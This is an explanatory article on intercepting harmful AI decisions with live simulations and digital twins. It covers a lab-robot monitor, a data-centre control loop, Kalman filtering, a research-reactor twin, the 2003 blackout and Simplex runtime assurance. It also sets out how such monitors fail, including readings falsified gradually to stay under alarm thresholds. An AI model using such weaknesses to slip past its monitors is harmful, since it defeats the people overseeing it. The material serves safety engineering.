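# Monitoring deployed AI decisions with a live simulation: can harm be intercepted in time?

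## What does it mean to monitor an AI system with a live simulation?

Live-simulation monitoring supervises an AI system while it is in use. A computer model of the real situation runs alongside the system and takes in new data as they arrive. When the AI makes a decision, the model predicts the consequences. If they look harmful, the monitor warns someone or blocks the decision. The aim is to catch a bad decision before it takes effect.

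*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system from Google that stands between an AI agent (a language model that plans and issues commands) and a robot that handles liquids. Before any command reaches the robot, VERID copies its current model of the workbench and runs the command in the copy. In one experiment, the agent had to bring four dye stocks to target concentrations, and it proposed lowering all eight of the robot's pipette tips into a trough at once. In the simulation, the tips needed at least 72.0 mm but the trough was 71.2 mm long, so VERID blocked the move. In the same turn, the agent changed its plan to mix with seven tips (63.0 mm) and take samples with four at a time.

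The stakes were only a damaged instrument and some dyed water, but the case shows why the simulation has to be live. Delley and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the code alone whether a command is safe. A command to draw liquid from a well, for example, is fine unless an earlier step emptied the well.

### The loop

Data-centre cooling shows the whole procedure in order. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, set it out as an algorithm for an AI that adjusts fans, air temperature and chilled water to save energy without overheating the servers. Each time round, the following happens:

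1. Sensors report the present state of the plant.
2. Software corrects the simulation so that it agrees with those readings.
3. The AI puts forward one or more settings. Each is a proposed action, a decision that the AI has made but that has not yet taken effect.
4. The simulation runs each proposed action forward and produces a predicted outcome.
5. The monitor compares that outcome with a safety specification, the explicit statement of which states or outcomes count as harmful. Here the air entering the servers must stay between 18 and 27 °C, with a relative humidity between 30% and 60%.
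6. If the outcome breaks a limit, the monitor raises an alert or intervenes. In this design, software swaps the action for the nearest safe one, and an engineer can review the choice before it goes out. Other systems refuse the action and switch to a fallback, a simpler behaviour that engineers already trust.

Then the loop starts again, in a data centre every few minutes or so.

Step 5 is easy to overlook. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) points out, for telecommunication networks, that predicting what an action will do does not settle whether it should go ahead. Somebody had to set the range of 18 to 27 °C. In the laboratory, geometry determined much of what was acceptable, since a row of tips either fits a trough or doesn't, but most harms that people worry about are harder to specify.

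Zhang and colleagues report energy savings of up to 4.09% with no breach of the limits. However, they trained and tested the controllers in a simulation of a real data centre, so they measured breaches with the same kind of model that did the checking. Their results show that the loop can run, but not that it would keep a real server hall cool.

### Models, shadows and twins

Engineers call the simulation in this loop a digital twin. A digital twin simulates a particular real system, stays up to date with data from it, and can send results back. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) makes this two-way exchange central to its definition and uses it to distinguish a twin from an ordinary simulation.

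People use the term "digital twin" loosely. In *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018) sorted the manufacturing literature by how data move between the real thing and its copy. With a digital model, people transfer data by hand in both directions, so the model doesn't reflect changes in the real machine until someone edits it. A digital shadow takes in data automatically, but nothing flows back automatically. They reserved "digital twin" for systems where data move automatically in both directions, and found little literature on twins in that sense and more on models and shadows.

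The type of simulation affects whether harm can be intercepted. A digital model will soon be checking decisions against a situation that no longer exists. A digital shadow may predict harm well but have no automatic way to stop it. Kritzinger and colleagues are stricter about the return path than the National Academies, who allow it to run through a person. A simulation that warns an operator on a screen would therefore count as a digital twin under the National Academies' definition, but as a shadow under the stricter one. The looser definition seems more useful here, because a warning that a person acts on can prevent harm just as an automatic block can.

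The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010, during technology planning at NASA. Engineers wanted a simulation that used sensor updates and fleet history to mirror the life of its "flying twin". Much of the early work concerned wear in airframes and engines, where engineers can update the simulation after the aircraft lands. That is soon enough for maintenance but too late for checking a decision due in two seconds. The methods behind digital twins are older than the term. Weather forecasters have long corrected numerical models with observations, and in model predictive control a controller chooses its next move by predicting the results of its options.

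### What the simulation has to contain

A monitor's designers can simulate the AI system, its surroundings, or both. Even with an exact copy of the AI, the monitor needs a model of the surroundings to predict harm. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the AI takes action a in situation s, and M(s′ | s, a) the probability that the world then moves to situation s′. A copy of the AI supplies only π, which predicts the action, but the monitor already has the action it is reviewing. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on s′, which M predicts. For example, a perfect copy of a car's driving software would reproduce the decision to change lanes but would not show where the car behind ends up.

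If the proposed action is a complete plan, the monitor only needs to simulate the surroundings. In VERID, for example, the agent submits a finished block of commands, and the simulated workbench runs it. If the AI will keep making decisions along the way, the monitor also needs a copy of the AI. The monitor predicts the next situation, runs the copy to get its next action, predicts the situation that follows, and repeats this for as many steps ahead as needed.

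### Testing beforehand and checking during use

Most simulation of AI systems happens before deployment. Engineers test the system in a large number of recorded or invented situations and then decide whether to release it. These tests can run all night, and if the system fails, the engineers work on it further. A runtime check simulates only the current situation and one pending decision, and it has to finish before the decision takes effect, but it covers situations that no tester thought of.

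A simulation can use live data and still be a test rather than a runtime check. The simulation in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) covers the airspace of the London Area Control Centre and uses both historical and live operational data. It is meant to help develop and evaluate AI air traffic controllers, and it simulates the AI and its surroundings together. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), the same project also aims to run a live shadow trial, in which the AI follows real traffic while people control the traffic. This is a sensible way to learn how good the AI is, but there is nothing to intercept because none of the AI's decisions would reach an aircraft.

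The same gap exists in laboratories. According to *PRISM* (2026), most digital twins in laboratory automation document what happened, trace the execution or monitor it in real time, but do not validate a procedure before the robot carries it out. VERID and the design in *Self-Building Labs* (2026) are exceptions. In that design, new observations continually update the twin, and every physical command has to pass through guardrails, which are runtime monitors that check a language-model agent's proposed actions. A separate "safety agent" writes the guardrails after working through scenarios in the twin, so some of the prediction happens in advance and the guardrails apply a set of rules at the moment of decision.

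### Predictive and reactive monitors

A runtime monitor is any component that checks a system's behaviour while it operates, and many don't use simulation. A reactive monitor checks only the current state and action. Examples include an alarm that sounds when a server hall reaches 27 °C and a rule that refuses any payment above $10,000 without a person's authorisation. A predictive monitor predicts where the current state and action will lead, up to a horizon, which is the number of seconds or steps it looks ahead. It would sound the alarm at 24 °C if it predicted that a new fan setting would bring the hall to 27 °C in twenty minutes.

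*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) precisely defines the difference between reactive and predictive monitoring. It represents a rule as a function f that takes the record of an AI system's inputs and outputs and returns a value such as "satisfied", "undecided" or "violated". If x(t) is the record up to now, a reactive monitor computes f(x(t)), so its result can depend on earlier events as well as the present. A predictive monitor with a horizon of k steps estimates the probability, given x(t), that f(x(t+k)) will be "violated", and acts when that probability is too high. In their system, another component then changes the agent's inputs or replaces its outputs.

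Whether a monitor is reactive or predictive is separate from whether it reports violations or prevents them. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) uses "runtime verification" for monitors that observe a system and report violations, and "runtime enforcement" for those that step in to prevent them. The payment rule is reactive, yet it stops the money before it moves, while a predictive monitor might only write to a log.

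So prediction is worth the effort mainly when an action looks harmless now and the harm comes later. The eight pipette tips are a weak case for simulation, because a simple length check would have caught them. A stronger case is a long block of commands in which the fortieth draws from a well that the twelfth has emptied. Each command looks fine on its own, but VERID tracks the volumes as it simulates the block, so it can catch the error before the first command runs.

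### The CSIRO pattern

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a general version of this idea in its catalogue of reusable designs, or "patterns", for responsible AI (RAI). The pattern is called *RAI Digital Twin*, and an earlier version in the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) is called "ethical digital twin". The pattern covers testing before deployment, but CSIRO also proposes that the twin can use real-time data to assess the AI system's decisions during operation and send the results to the system or its user before a harmful decision takes effect.

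To respond to a detected risk, CSIRO suggests a companion pattern, the *AI Mode Switcher*, which works like a kill switch and lets people turn the AI component on and off. In the twin's entry, the switcher turns the AI off when the twin detects a risk, but in the switcher's own entry, the twin alerts the user, who may then decide to turn the AI off. Warnings are often most urgent in systems that run in or near real time, but CSIRO cautions that the switcher might be a problem in those systems because repeatedly switching the AI on and off could hurt performance.

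CSIRO lists two drawbacks of the twin. The twin cannot fully represent the real world, so it is limited by the quality of its simulation model, and running and maintaining it costs money on top of the AI system. CSIRO also describes the twin as a simulation of the AI system, which would not be enough for the reason given above. Presumably CSIRO means the system's surroundings as well, because the tools it names simulate those.

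The tools CSIRO lists under "known uses" are weak evidence for the pattern, because all three are chiefly for development and testing. NVIDIA DRIVE Sim and rfPro simulate driving, and AirSim provides a simulated drone in a 3D environment. CSIRO also lists DRIVE Sim and rfPro as known uses of *System-Level RAI Simulation*, a separate pattern that is explicitly for use before deployment. Even the reference CSIRO attaches to its runtime claim is the 2017 paper on CARLA, an open simulator of urban driving. This doesn't count against the design, but the pattern is best read as a proposal, since none of these examples shows a twin stopping a decision in a running system.

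### Three conditions for interception

Such a monitor can intercept harm only if its prediction is correct, the prediction comes early enough, and something effective acts on it. All three conditions must hold for the same decision, so modest weaknesses compound. If each condition holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones do, the monitor stops about 73% of harmful decisions.

In another experiment, VERID failed to predict an error. The agent diluted dyes in a series of steps, each meant to halve the concentration, and the procedure went through to the robot. The tips worked at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, so about 68–70% of the dye carried over at each step instead of 50%. VERID's simulation tracks volumes, positions and time, but it does not model how dye settles. The agent noticed the discrepancy in the measurements after the run and suspected poor mixing.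 A person found the full cause by watching the video.

A correct prediction must also come early enough for someone to stop the action. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) sets the deadline for robots at the point where "intervention becomes infeasible", which can come well before the harm. For example, a car passes this point when it can no longer brake in time, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

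According to the same survey, "detection alone cannot prevent harm". Preventing harm also requires a person or mechanism that can stop the action, and a safe state for the system to enter. A data centre's fans may keep running at their old settings for a while after the AI that sets them is turned off, but if the AI steering a car at speed is turned off, a person or another system has to take over the steering.

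## How does the simulation stay in step with the real system?

Even a simulation that starts out correct soon drifts from the real system, because the model leaves things out, small errors add up, and unmodeled events occur. Sensor readings can't replace the simulation because they are noisy, arrive late and cover only some of the quantities that matter. The usual solution is state estimation, which combines the model's predictions with the readings. The "state" is the set of quantities the simulation needs to predict what happens next, such as a car's position and speed.

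### Predict, compare, correct

State estimation repeats three steps:

1. The model predicts the present state from the previous estimate.
2. Software compares that prediction with a new measurement.
3. Software moves the estimate towards the measurement. It moves further if the prediction is uncertain and less far if the measurement is.

The best-known method is the Kalman filter. Suppose a simulation predicts that a car is 10.0 m past a marker, with a variance of 4 m². (Variance is the square of the typical error, so the prediction is typically off by about 2 m.) A sensor then measures 12.0 m, with a variance of 1 m². *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) gives the formulas for this case. The gain, K, is the share of the gap that the filter closes:

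- K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8
- New estimate = 10.0 + 0.8 × (12.0 − 10.0) = 11.6 m
- New variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8 m²

The estimate is closer to the measurement because the sensor is more reliable than the model. Its variance is lower than that of the model or the sensor alone. *State Estimation* (2026) describes this step as a weighted average of prediction and measurement and proves that no other linear weighting does better.

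The next prediction adds uncertainty again. If it adds 3.2 m², the variance returns to 4 m² and the cycle repeats with the same gain. If a reading is missing, the filter keeps the prediction as its estimate, and the variance rises to 7.2 m² at the next step. The gain for the next reading is then 7.2 / 8.2, or about 0.88, so the filter gives more weight to the sensor after a gap.

Real systems have many quantities, and the same formulas work with matrices. This lets the filter correct its estimates of quantities that no sensor measures. For example, if the car is repeatedly further along than predicted, the filter also raises its estimate of the speed.

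All of this depends on the variances, which engineers have to supply. If they set the variance of the prediction at 0.01 instead of 4, the gain falls to about 0.01, the same reading moves the estimate by only 2 cm, and the simulation runs almost as if it had no sensor.

The Kalman filter has alternatives. Akbarian, Fitzgerald and Kihl (2020), in *Synchronization in Digital Twins for Industrial Control Systems*, compared three ways to make a digital twin follow a ball rolling on a tilting beam. The "real" ball was itself a simulation, and the network between it and the twin delayed messages by 40 ms and lost 2.5% of them.

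- **Copied controller:** The twin used a copy of the real controller and fed it the real ball's position. It became unstable, since the controller was reacting to one ball while steering another.
- **Kalman filter:** The twin had an average error of 0.0193, where the ball's initial target position was 1, and took 11.22 s to settle.
- **Tracking controller:** A new controller pushed the model's ball towards the real ball's position. The average error was 0.0054 and the twin settled in 1.77 s.

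Akbarian and colleagues prefer the tracking controller, but it's less clear that a monitor should use it. The controller makes the simulated ball's position match the real one by giving the model inputs that the real beam never received. If the model misrepresents how the ball responds, these inputs can hide the error until the monitor simulates a proposed action. The experiment measured how well each twin followed the ball, not how well it predicted the effect of a new command.

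### Late and missing data

Each reading is already old when the simulation receives it. If a car travels at 15 m/s and its position reading is 0.2 s old, the car is now 3 m past the reported position. So each reading needs a time stamp from the moment of measurement. The software can then correct its estimate for that moment and run the model forward to the present, which here moves the estimated position forward 3 m.

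The correction is only as accurate as the model. If the driver brakes at 6 m/s² during those 0.2 s, a model that assumes constant speed puts the car 0.12 m too far ahead, which hardly matters. If the reading is 2 s old and the driver brakes at that rate throughout, the error is 12 m.

Muzy (2026), in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, states the general rule that the delay in the data must not exceed the time over which the model can safely extrapolate. That time depends on the system; Muzy's example is a spacecraft's digital twin. The article is conceptual and includes no experiments, but the rule seems hard to dispute. Muzy also warns that a twin can pass this check at every update and still drift over weeks or months, for instance if ground stations keep dropping out.

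The sampling rate, which is how often a sensor takes a reading, matters for the same reason. At one reading a second, the car travels 15 m between readings. Faster sampling shortens that distance but doesn't reduce the delay before each reading arrives.

Time stamps also help only if the clocks are synchronized, because a clock that is 0.2 s wrong has the same effect as an uncorrected delay. In *Digital Twin in Safety-Critical Robotics Applications*, Baidya, Das and colleagues (2022) ran a robot arm and its virtual copy on separate computers. As the arms moved, their software compared both the positions and the time stamps, and alerted the user if either gap passed a threshold. The user then knows that the two arms are out of step, but not why.

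### PUR-1: a twin of a working reactor

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin of PUR-1, a small research reactor in a pool of water at Purdue University. PUR-1 is the first US reactor licensed to run on fully digital instruments and controls, which monitor more than 2,000 parameters. The twin uses the positions of the control rods, the reactor's power and the temperature of the pool to calculate quantities that the instruments don't show directly, such as how neutrons are distributed through the core.

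The detailed physics models are far too slow for live use. On a computing cluster, simulating the neutrons typically takes about 2 hours, and simulating heat and water flow takes 8.6 hours. The team therefore cut each neutron simulation to about 18 minutes, ran about 2,500 of them in advance, and used the results to train surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow simulations. Simpler equations that treat the whole core as a single point predict the reactor's power over time.

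The heat simulation has no surrogate. A live run takes about 100 s, so part of its forecast period has already passed when the operator sees the result. This delay is tolerable only because temperatures in the reactor change slowly.

A Kalman filter estimates the number of neutrons in the core and the number of unstable atoms that will release more neutrons later. If messages from the reactor go missing, the filter relies on its predictions until the data return.

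Theos and colleagues tested the twin over two cycles in which the reactor went from zero to 10% power, then to 65%, and back to zero. The twin produced new results once a second, in time with the reactor's control system. Its predicted power differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average, just inside the team's target of 10%. They attribute the difference mainly to imperfect calibration of the control rods and errors that passed from one model to the next. The twin is "synchronised" in the sense that its results arrive on time, but they can still be wrong by an amount that matters.

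A team could easily overestimate the accuracy of the surrogate for the neutron distribution by checking it only against the simulation it imitates. The surrogate differed from that simulation by 3.62% on average, but its average error against measurements from gold foils in the reactor was 17.81%.

To keep up, the twin has to finish each cycle within 1,000 ms. In separate tests, sending up to 2,000 signals over an encrypted link took about 390 ms, which would leave 610 ms for calculating and displaying the results. Calculating the power and whether the chain reaction is growing or shrinking fits within that time. The three-dimensional map of the neutrons sometimes takes longer, mostly because it has to be drawn on the screen. Other parts of the twin can use the numbers before the map is drawn.

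Operators, not the twin or any other AI system, controlled the reactor in this test. They requested a forecast before moving a control rod, then decided for themselves what to do. Data leave the reactor through a one-way link, so the twin cannot send commands back. It can send commands only to a separate test rig in the same pool, which moves its own rod to change the number of neutrons slightly. Theos and colleagues describe automatic controllers for that rod, but the full-cycle test covered only support for operators. In the stricter terms of Kritzinger and colleagues, PUR-1 has a digital shadow of the reactor and a digital twin of the test rig. The work is good evidence that a simulation can keep pace with a real reactor, but it doesn't show that a simulation can intercept a bad command.

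### Corrupted and falsified readings

Sensors break, and people can tamper with them. The Kalman filter's comparison step offers some protection, because a reading far from the prediction is suspicious. PUR-1's twin squares the gap between the two and divides the result by the gap's expected variance. In the car example, the gap is 2 m and its variance is 4 + 1 = 5, so the score is 4 / 5 = 0.8. With an alarm threshold of 3.84, only 5% of readings from a working, untampered sensor would set off the alarm. The 12 m reading passes, but a reading of 15 m would score 5 and set off the alarm.

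A 5% rate still means about three false alarms a minute if the check runs every second. The twin can therefore count alarms over time, which helps distinguish a brief disturbance from a lasting fault or an attack.

An alarm of this kind shows that the model's prediction and the sensor's reading differ, but not which is wrong. If the car really has shot forward, discarding the reading would be a serious mistake. An attacker can also falsify readings gradually, so that each one stays under the threshold and the estimate moves with the false readings. Encryption protects data on the way to the twin but can't correct a reading that was already wrong when it left the sensor. For that, engineers need an independent source, such as a different type of sensor.

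Most bad data have more ordinary causes. In PUR-1's test rig, an ultrasonic sensor picked up echoes from nearby objects and gave false position readings. The team moved the sensor and averaged its readings, which reduces noise but adds some delay.

### The blackout of August 2003

A live model can also stop matching the real system while most of the sensors work properly. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. People, not AI, made the decisions that afternoon, but the grid operators relied on a live model much like the ones above. The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

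The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw the reliability of a large part of the grid, including the lines of the Ohio utility FirstEnergy. Every five minutes, MISO normally ran a state estimator, which combined readings with a model of the network. Another program then simulated possible failures, such as the loss of a power line, to test whether the rest of the grid could withstand them.

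At about 12:15, the estimator's results stopped matching the readings. A line was out of service, but the model still had it in service because nobody had yet set up the automatic link for its status. An analyst corrected this and got a good result at 13:00, but had turned off the five-minute trigger while looking for the problem and forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

Staff noticed the problem at about 14:40. By then another line had failed, also without an automatic link to the model, and the estimator could not find a solution. A MISO operator mistakenly said that this line was in service, and nobody corrected the error until a phone call to a neighbouring grid operator at about 15:29. The programs were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before failures began to cascade across the grid.

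Meanwhile, FirstEnergy's alarm software had frozen shortly after 14:14. Readings from the grid kept coming in but no longer triggered alarms, so the operators assumed that all was well. They had no system to warn them that the alarms had failed. After two servers crashed, the pens on the control room's charts kept drawing the last valid values as flat lines. When another utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working.

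The Task Force later reconstructed the state of the grid and simulated more than 800 possible failures. Until 15:05, the grid could have withstood any of them. Then a FirstEnergy line touched a tree and shut down. After that, some further failures would have overloaded other lines. MISO did not discover the loss of that line until the evening. By 15:46, the only remaining option was to cut off a large block of customers around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late for that.

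So there were about 40 minutes in which a correct warning could have made a difference. Even a correct warning might not have been enough, since FirstEnergy's operators discounted several of the warnings they did receive. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the power industry's reliability body, NERC, rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and traces the causes to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. That seems right, but people will always forget to turn things back on, so a live monitor should show how old its data are and raise an alarm when its own updates stop.

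### Live data for software agents

For an AI agent that works on a computer, the "real system" consists of things like files, accounts and web pages. A program can read a file exactly, so there is no measurement noise to filter out. The difficulty is getting an up-to-date view of everything that the proposed action could affect. A monitor has several sources:

- **File and account state:** The monitor reads the relevant files, balances or permissions directly, if it has access to them.
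- **Interface snapshots:** A screenshot or a copy of a web page's structure captures what the agent can see, but not the records on the server behind it.
- **Action logs:** The monitor starts from a known state and replays everything the agent has done since. This works only if every action had its expected effect and nobody else changed anything.
- **A restored sandbox copy:** A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. The monitor copies it and runs the proposed action in the copy, so it doesn't need a separate model of how the software behaves.

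A sandbox copy comes closest to a perfect simulation, but it has to be complete. *DeltaBox* (2026) divides a sandbox's state into its files and the memory of its running programs, and points out that restoring only one leaves the two inconsistent. For example, if the files go back to an earlier version but a program keeps running, its memory may refer to text that is no longer on the disk. Some coding agents restore only the files and lose the state of any running programs.

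*TenonAgent* (2026) avoids copying memory by rebuilding the sandbox between actions. This is safe only if each action runs as a fresh process and finishes completely, and anything that later actions need is in designated folders. If the agent depends on a background server or an open connection, the system keeps the original sandbox running instead.

Neither approach covers anything outside the sandbox. *Agent libOS* (2026) can save an agent's processes, messages and pending actions, but its snapshots leave out the state of outside providers. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that restoring an earlier state cannot undo what an agent has already done on an external service, such as transferring money. A monitor that tests a payment in a copy must therefore disconnect the copy from the real bank and use a stand-in, so the reliability of the result depends on how closely the stand-in matches the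 bank's behavior.

Other people are even harder to simulate. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a shared folder. A copy of the folder can show which files would disappear, but not that a colleague is about to save a week's work there. The copy may also be out of date by the time the agent acts, and the system has no measurement like the car's speed to correct it with. But the system can record the version number of every file the check relied on, and refuse the action if any of them has changed. For remote services, this works only if the service provides version numbers and can check them as it carries out the action.

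## How does the monitor judge a decision before it takes effect?

An up-to-date simulation can predict where a proposed action leads, but the monitor also needs a rule for when to refuse it. The rule must consider more than the action's immediate result, because a car that hasn't hit anything yet may already be unable to brake in time.

### Allowed and safe states

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, define the allowed set as all states in which no harm is happening now, and the safe set as the allowed states from which the system can go on avoiding harm. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour is in the allowed set but outside the safe set.

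Suppose an AI drives a vehicle at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 30 m ahead. It makes a new decision every 0.5 s, and each time it proposes to keep the same speed. The fallback is to brake at 6 m/s². The braking distance is v² / (2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, so the vehicle needs 15² / 12 = 18.75 m to stop.

A monitor that checks only the allowed set, one decision ahead, lets the vehicle continue at 30 m, 22.5 m and 15 m from the obstacle, because the vehicle will still be short of it half a second later. At 7.5 m, the monitor blocks the decision to continue for the first time. The vehicle then brakes but still hits the obstacle at about 11.6 m/s.

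A monitor that checks the safe set adds the braking distance:

- **At 30 m:** Continuing for one more decision takes 7.5 m and braking afterwards takes 18.75 m, which makes 26.25 m. That fits into 30 m, so the monitor admits the action.
- **At 22.5 m:** The same 26.25 m no longer fits, so the monitor refuses. The vehicle brakes at once and stops 3.75 m short of the obstacle.

These figures assume that the monitor responds instantly and that the brakes work exactly as the model predicts.

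The safe set depends on what the system can do to escape. If the vehicle could also steer into an empty lane, it would be safe at some distances where braking alone would fail. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest possible safe set the "viability kernel". It contains every state from which at least one available series of actions avoids harm. A monitor with a single fallback protects a smaller set, so it sometimes blocks an action that would have been harmless.

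### The Simplex architecture

The classic way to build such a monitor is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the abilities of the other. It has four parts:

- **An untrusted controller** does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. It could be a neural network or a person.
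- **A trusted fallback** does the job less well or merely stops the system, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it works from a known set of states, the recoverable region.
- **A monitor** checks whether the proposed action would take the system out of that region.
- **A switch** gives control to the fallback if it would.

In the vehicle example, the recoverable region is every state in which the obstacle is further away than the braking distance. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways to run the check. The monitor can simulate one step and see whether the result is inside the region. It can also skip the simulation and check whether the current state is inside a smaller region, with a margin too wide for any single action to cross. Skipping the simulation is quicker but triggers the fallback more often.

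According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback in the traditional design stays in control permanently once it has taken over. That is acceptable for a vehicle that has stopped but not for one that still has a task to complete. They propose two conditions for handing control back. The monitor can simulate the untrusted controller for several steps and return control if it would not have to intervene again, or it can wait until the system is a set distance inside the region. Both conditions require more than the system being safe again, which keeps control from switching back and forth.

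An AI trained behind such a monitor may not learn to avoid unrecoverable actions itself. In one experiment, neural networks learned to balance a pendulum upright. For some of them, the training software replaced each unrecoverable action they proposed with the fallback's action and trained them on that instead. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, these networks still proposed unrecoverable actions every time, probably because the substitutions had hidden their mistakes from the learning process. Other networks were penalized for each unrecoverable proposal during training, and they made none in the same tests.

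In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the idea. They explain that the design remains attractive because it doesn't require engineers to prove much about a large neural network, which they can't do.

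Engineers do have to prove things about the fallback, which is the difficult part of Simplex. A one-line formula describes the recoverable region of a braking car, but there may be no formula for a manoeuvring aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a way round this that uses live simulation. The monitor simulates one step of the proposed action, then the fallback from the resulting state. It admits the action if every state along the way is allowed and the last one lies in a small "backup set" known to be safe indefinitely. That set could be a car at rest, an aircraft circling in clear air or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Engineers then need to prove only that the backup set is safe, because the simulation checks the route to it.

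### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, go further and drop the requirement that the fallback is trustworthy. In their design, a planner that may itself be wrong suggests an escape plan at each step, and the monitor relies only on plans that it has checked:

1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
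2. The planner writes a plan that begins with this action and continues with commands meant to bring the system to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. The plan passes if it is "permanently safe", which means that every state along the way is allowed and the system could repeat the last command forever without harm.
4. If the plan passes, the monitor stores it in place of the old one. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
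5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor removes that command from the plan. Then the cycle begins again.

At 30 m, the vehicle's new plan is "continue for 0.5 s, then brake until stopped". The plan passes, so the vehicle continues, and "brake until stopped" remains in storage. At 22.5 m, the same plan fails, so the vehicle carries out the rest of the last plan that passed, and brakes.

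The proof that this is safe works by induction:

- **Start:** The monitor holds a plan that is permanently safe from the system's first state.
- **Step:** Suppose the monitor holds a plan that is permanently safe from the current state. It either keeps that plan or replaces it with another that has passed the same test. Carrying out the first command leads to an allowed state, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from there. So the monitor again holds a permanently safe plan at the next step.
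- **Conclusion:** The system is in an allowed state at every step.

The proof makes no use of how the AI or the planner works, so either can be as bad as you like. But it does rest on several assumptions:

- A permanently safe plan exists at the start.
- The monitor never passes a plan that isn't permanently safe. This requires an accurate model, including correct limits on outside disturbances such as wind.
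- The monitor knows the system's current state.
- The system carries out the stored commands, on time and as written.
- The definition of allowed states covers the harm in question.

The proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new plan, such as one that kept a vehicle parked forever. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions for the AI to keep full control. All of its actions must leave a way to safety, the planner must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every plan that is permanently safe. Few real planners will meet that standard, so the design will lead to some needless refusals.

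The researchers tested the design in two simulations. In the first, robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The researchers deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the planner at one point produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed, so the monitor rejected it and the robots safely followed the stored plan instead. With 12 robots, the monitor fell back on stored plans 10 times. All of the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

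The second simulation used a detailed model of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The planner was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The networks were designed for encounters between two aircraft, but the researchers used them with more than two. They set the monitor to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart. A separation below 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision.

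| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Two aircraft collided | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, and the smaller distance was better because the aircraft made smaller detours from their intended routes. With 15 aircraft, the monitor produced something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

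These are good demonstrations of the logic, but half a foot of margin was enough only because the same model produced both the monitor's predictions and the flights, much as in the data-centre tests. Real aircraft would need a larger margin, which the gap between the 500-foot and 1,500-foot limits provides.

### Four ways to look ahead

All of this depends on predicting what happens after the action, and there are four main ways to do that.

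Simulating **one path**, as the monitor did for the F-16s, takes the least computation. If the model is exact and nothing random happens, one path is enough. Otherwise the monitor misses every future that differs from the expected one, such as one in which a pedestrian steps off the kerb instead of waiting. Hobbs and colleagues add that predictions tend to become less accurate as the path gets longer, and that the software checks the path only at separate moments, so it can miss a brief violation between two of them.

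The monitor can instead simulate **many sampled paths**, randomly varying whatever is uncertain, and refuse the action if too many end badly. This estimates the probability of harm but can easily miss rare events. If one future in 200 ends in a crash, 100 samples will include no crashes about 61% of the time. The samples can also all share the same error. For example, if the simulated pedestrians never run, taking more samples won't show what happens when one does.

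**Reachable sets** cover every state that could occur within stated limits. If the monitor knows the vehicle's speed only to within 0.5 m/s, it has to allow for 15.5 m/s, at which continuing for one decision and then braking takes 27.8 m instead of 26.25 m. The monitor still admits the first action, but with less distance to spare. Mehmood and colleagues ran this kind of check on their seven robots, with small errors in position and speed, and the region that each robot might occupy grew as the prediction extended further ahead.

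A reachable set misses only what lies outside the stated limits, which makes it the strongest of these methods when the limits are right. Its usual fault is that it includes states that can't occur. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) that software has to enclose a curved set of states in a simpler shape, which adds these impossible states. The next step starts from the enlarged shape, so the excess builds up and the monitor intervenes too early. Exact methods avoid this but quickly require too much computation. According to *Physical AI*, the computation needed by methods that divide the possible states into a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, four variables give 100 million grid points, and the 16 variables of a single simulated F-16 give 10³².

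The fourth method is a **learned risk score**. Engineers train a neural network, often called a safety critic, on past experience to rate how dangerous an action is in a given situation. The monitor then needs only a threshold, not a simulation or a formula. Some monitors compare each score with the threshold, while those in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) add up the scores over time and raise an alarm when the total is too high.

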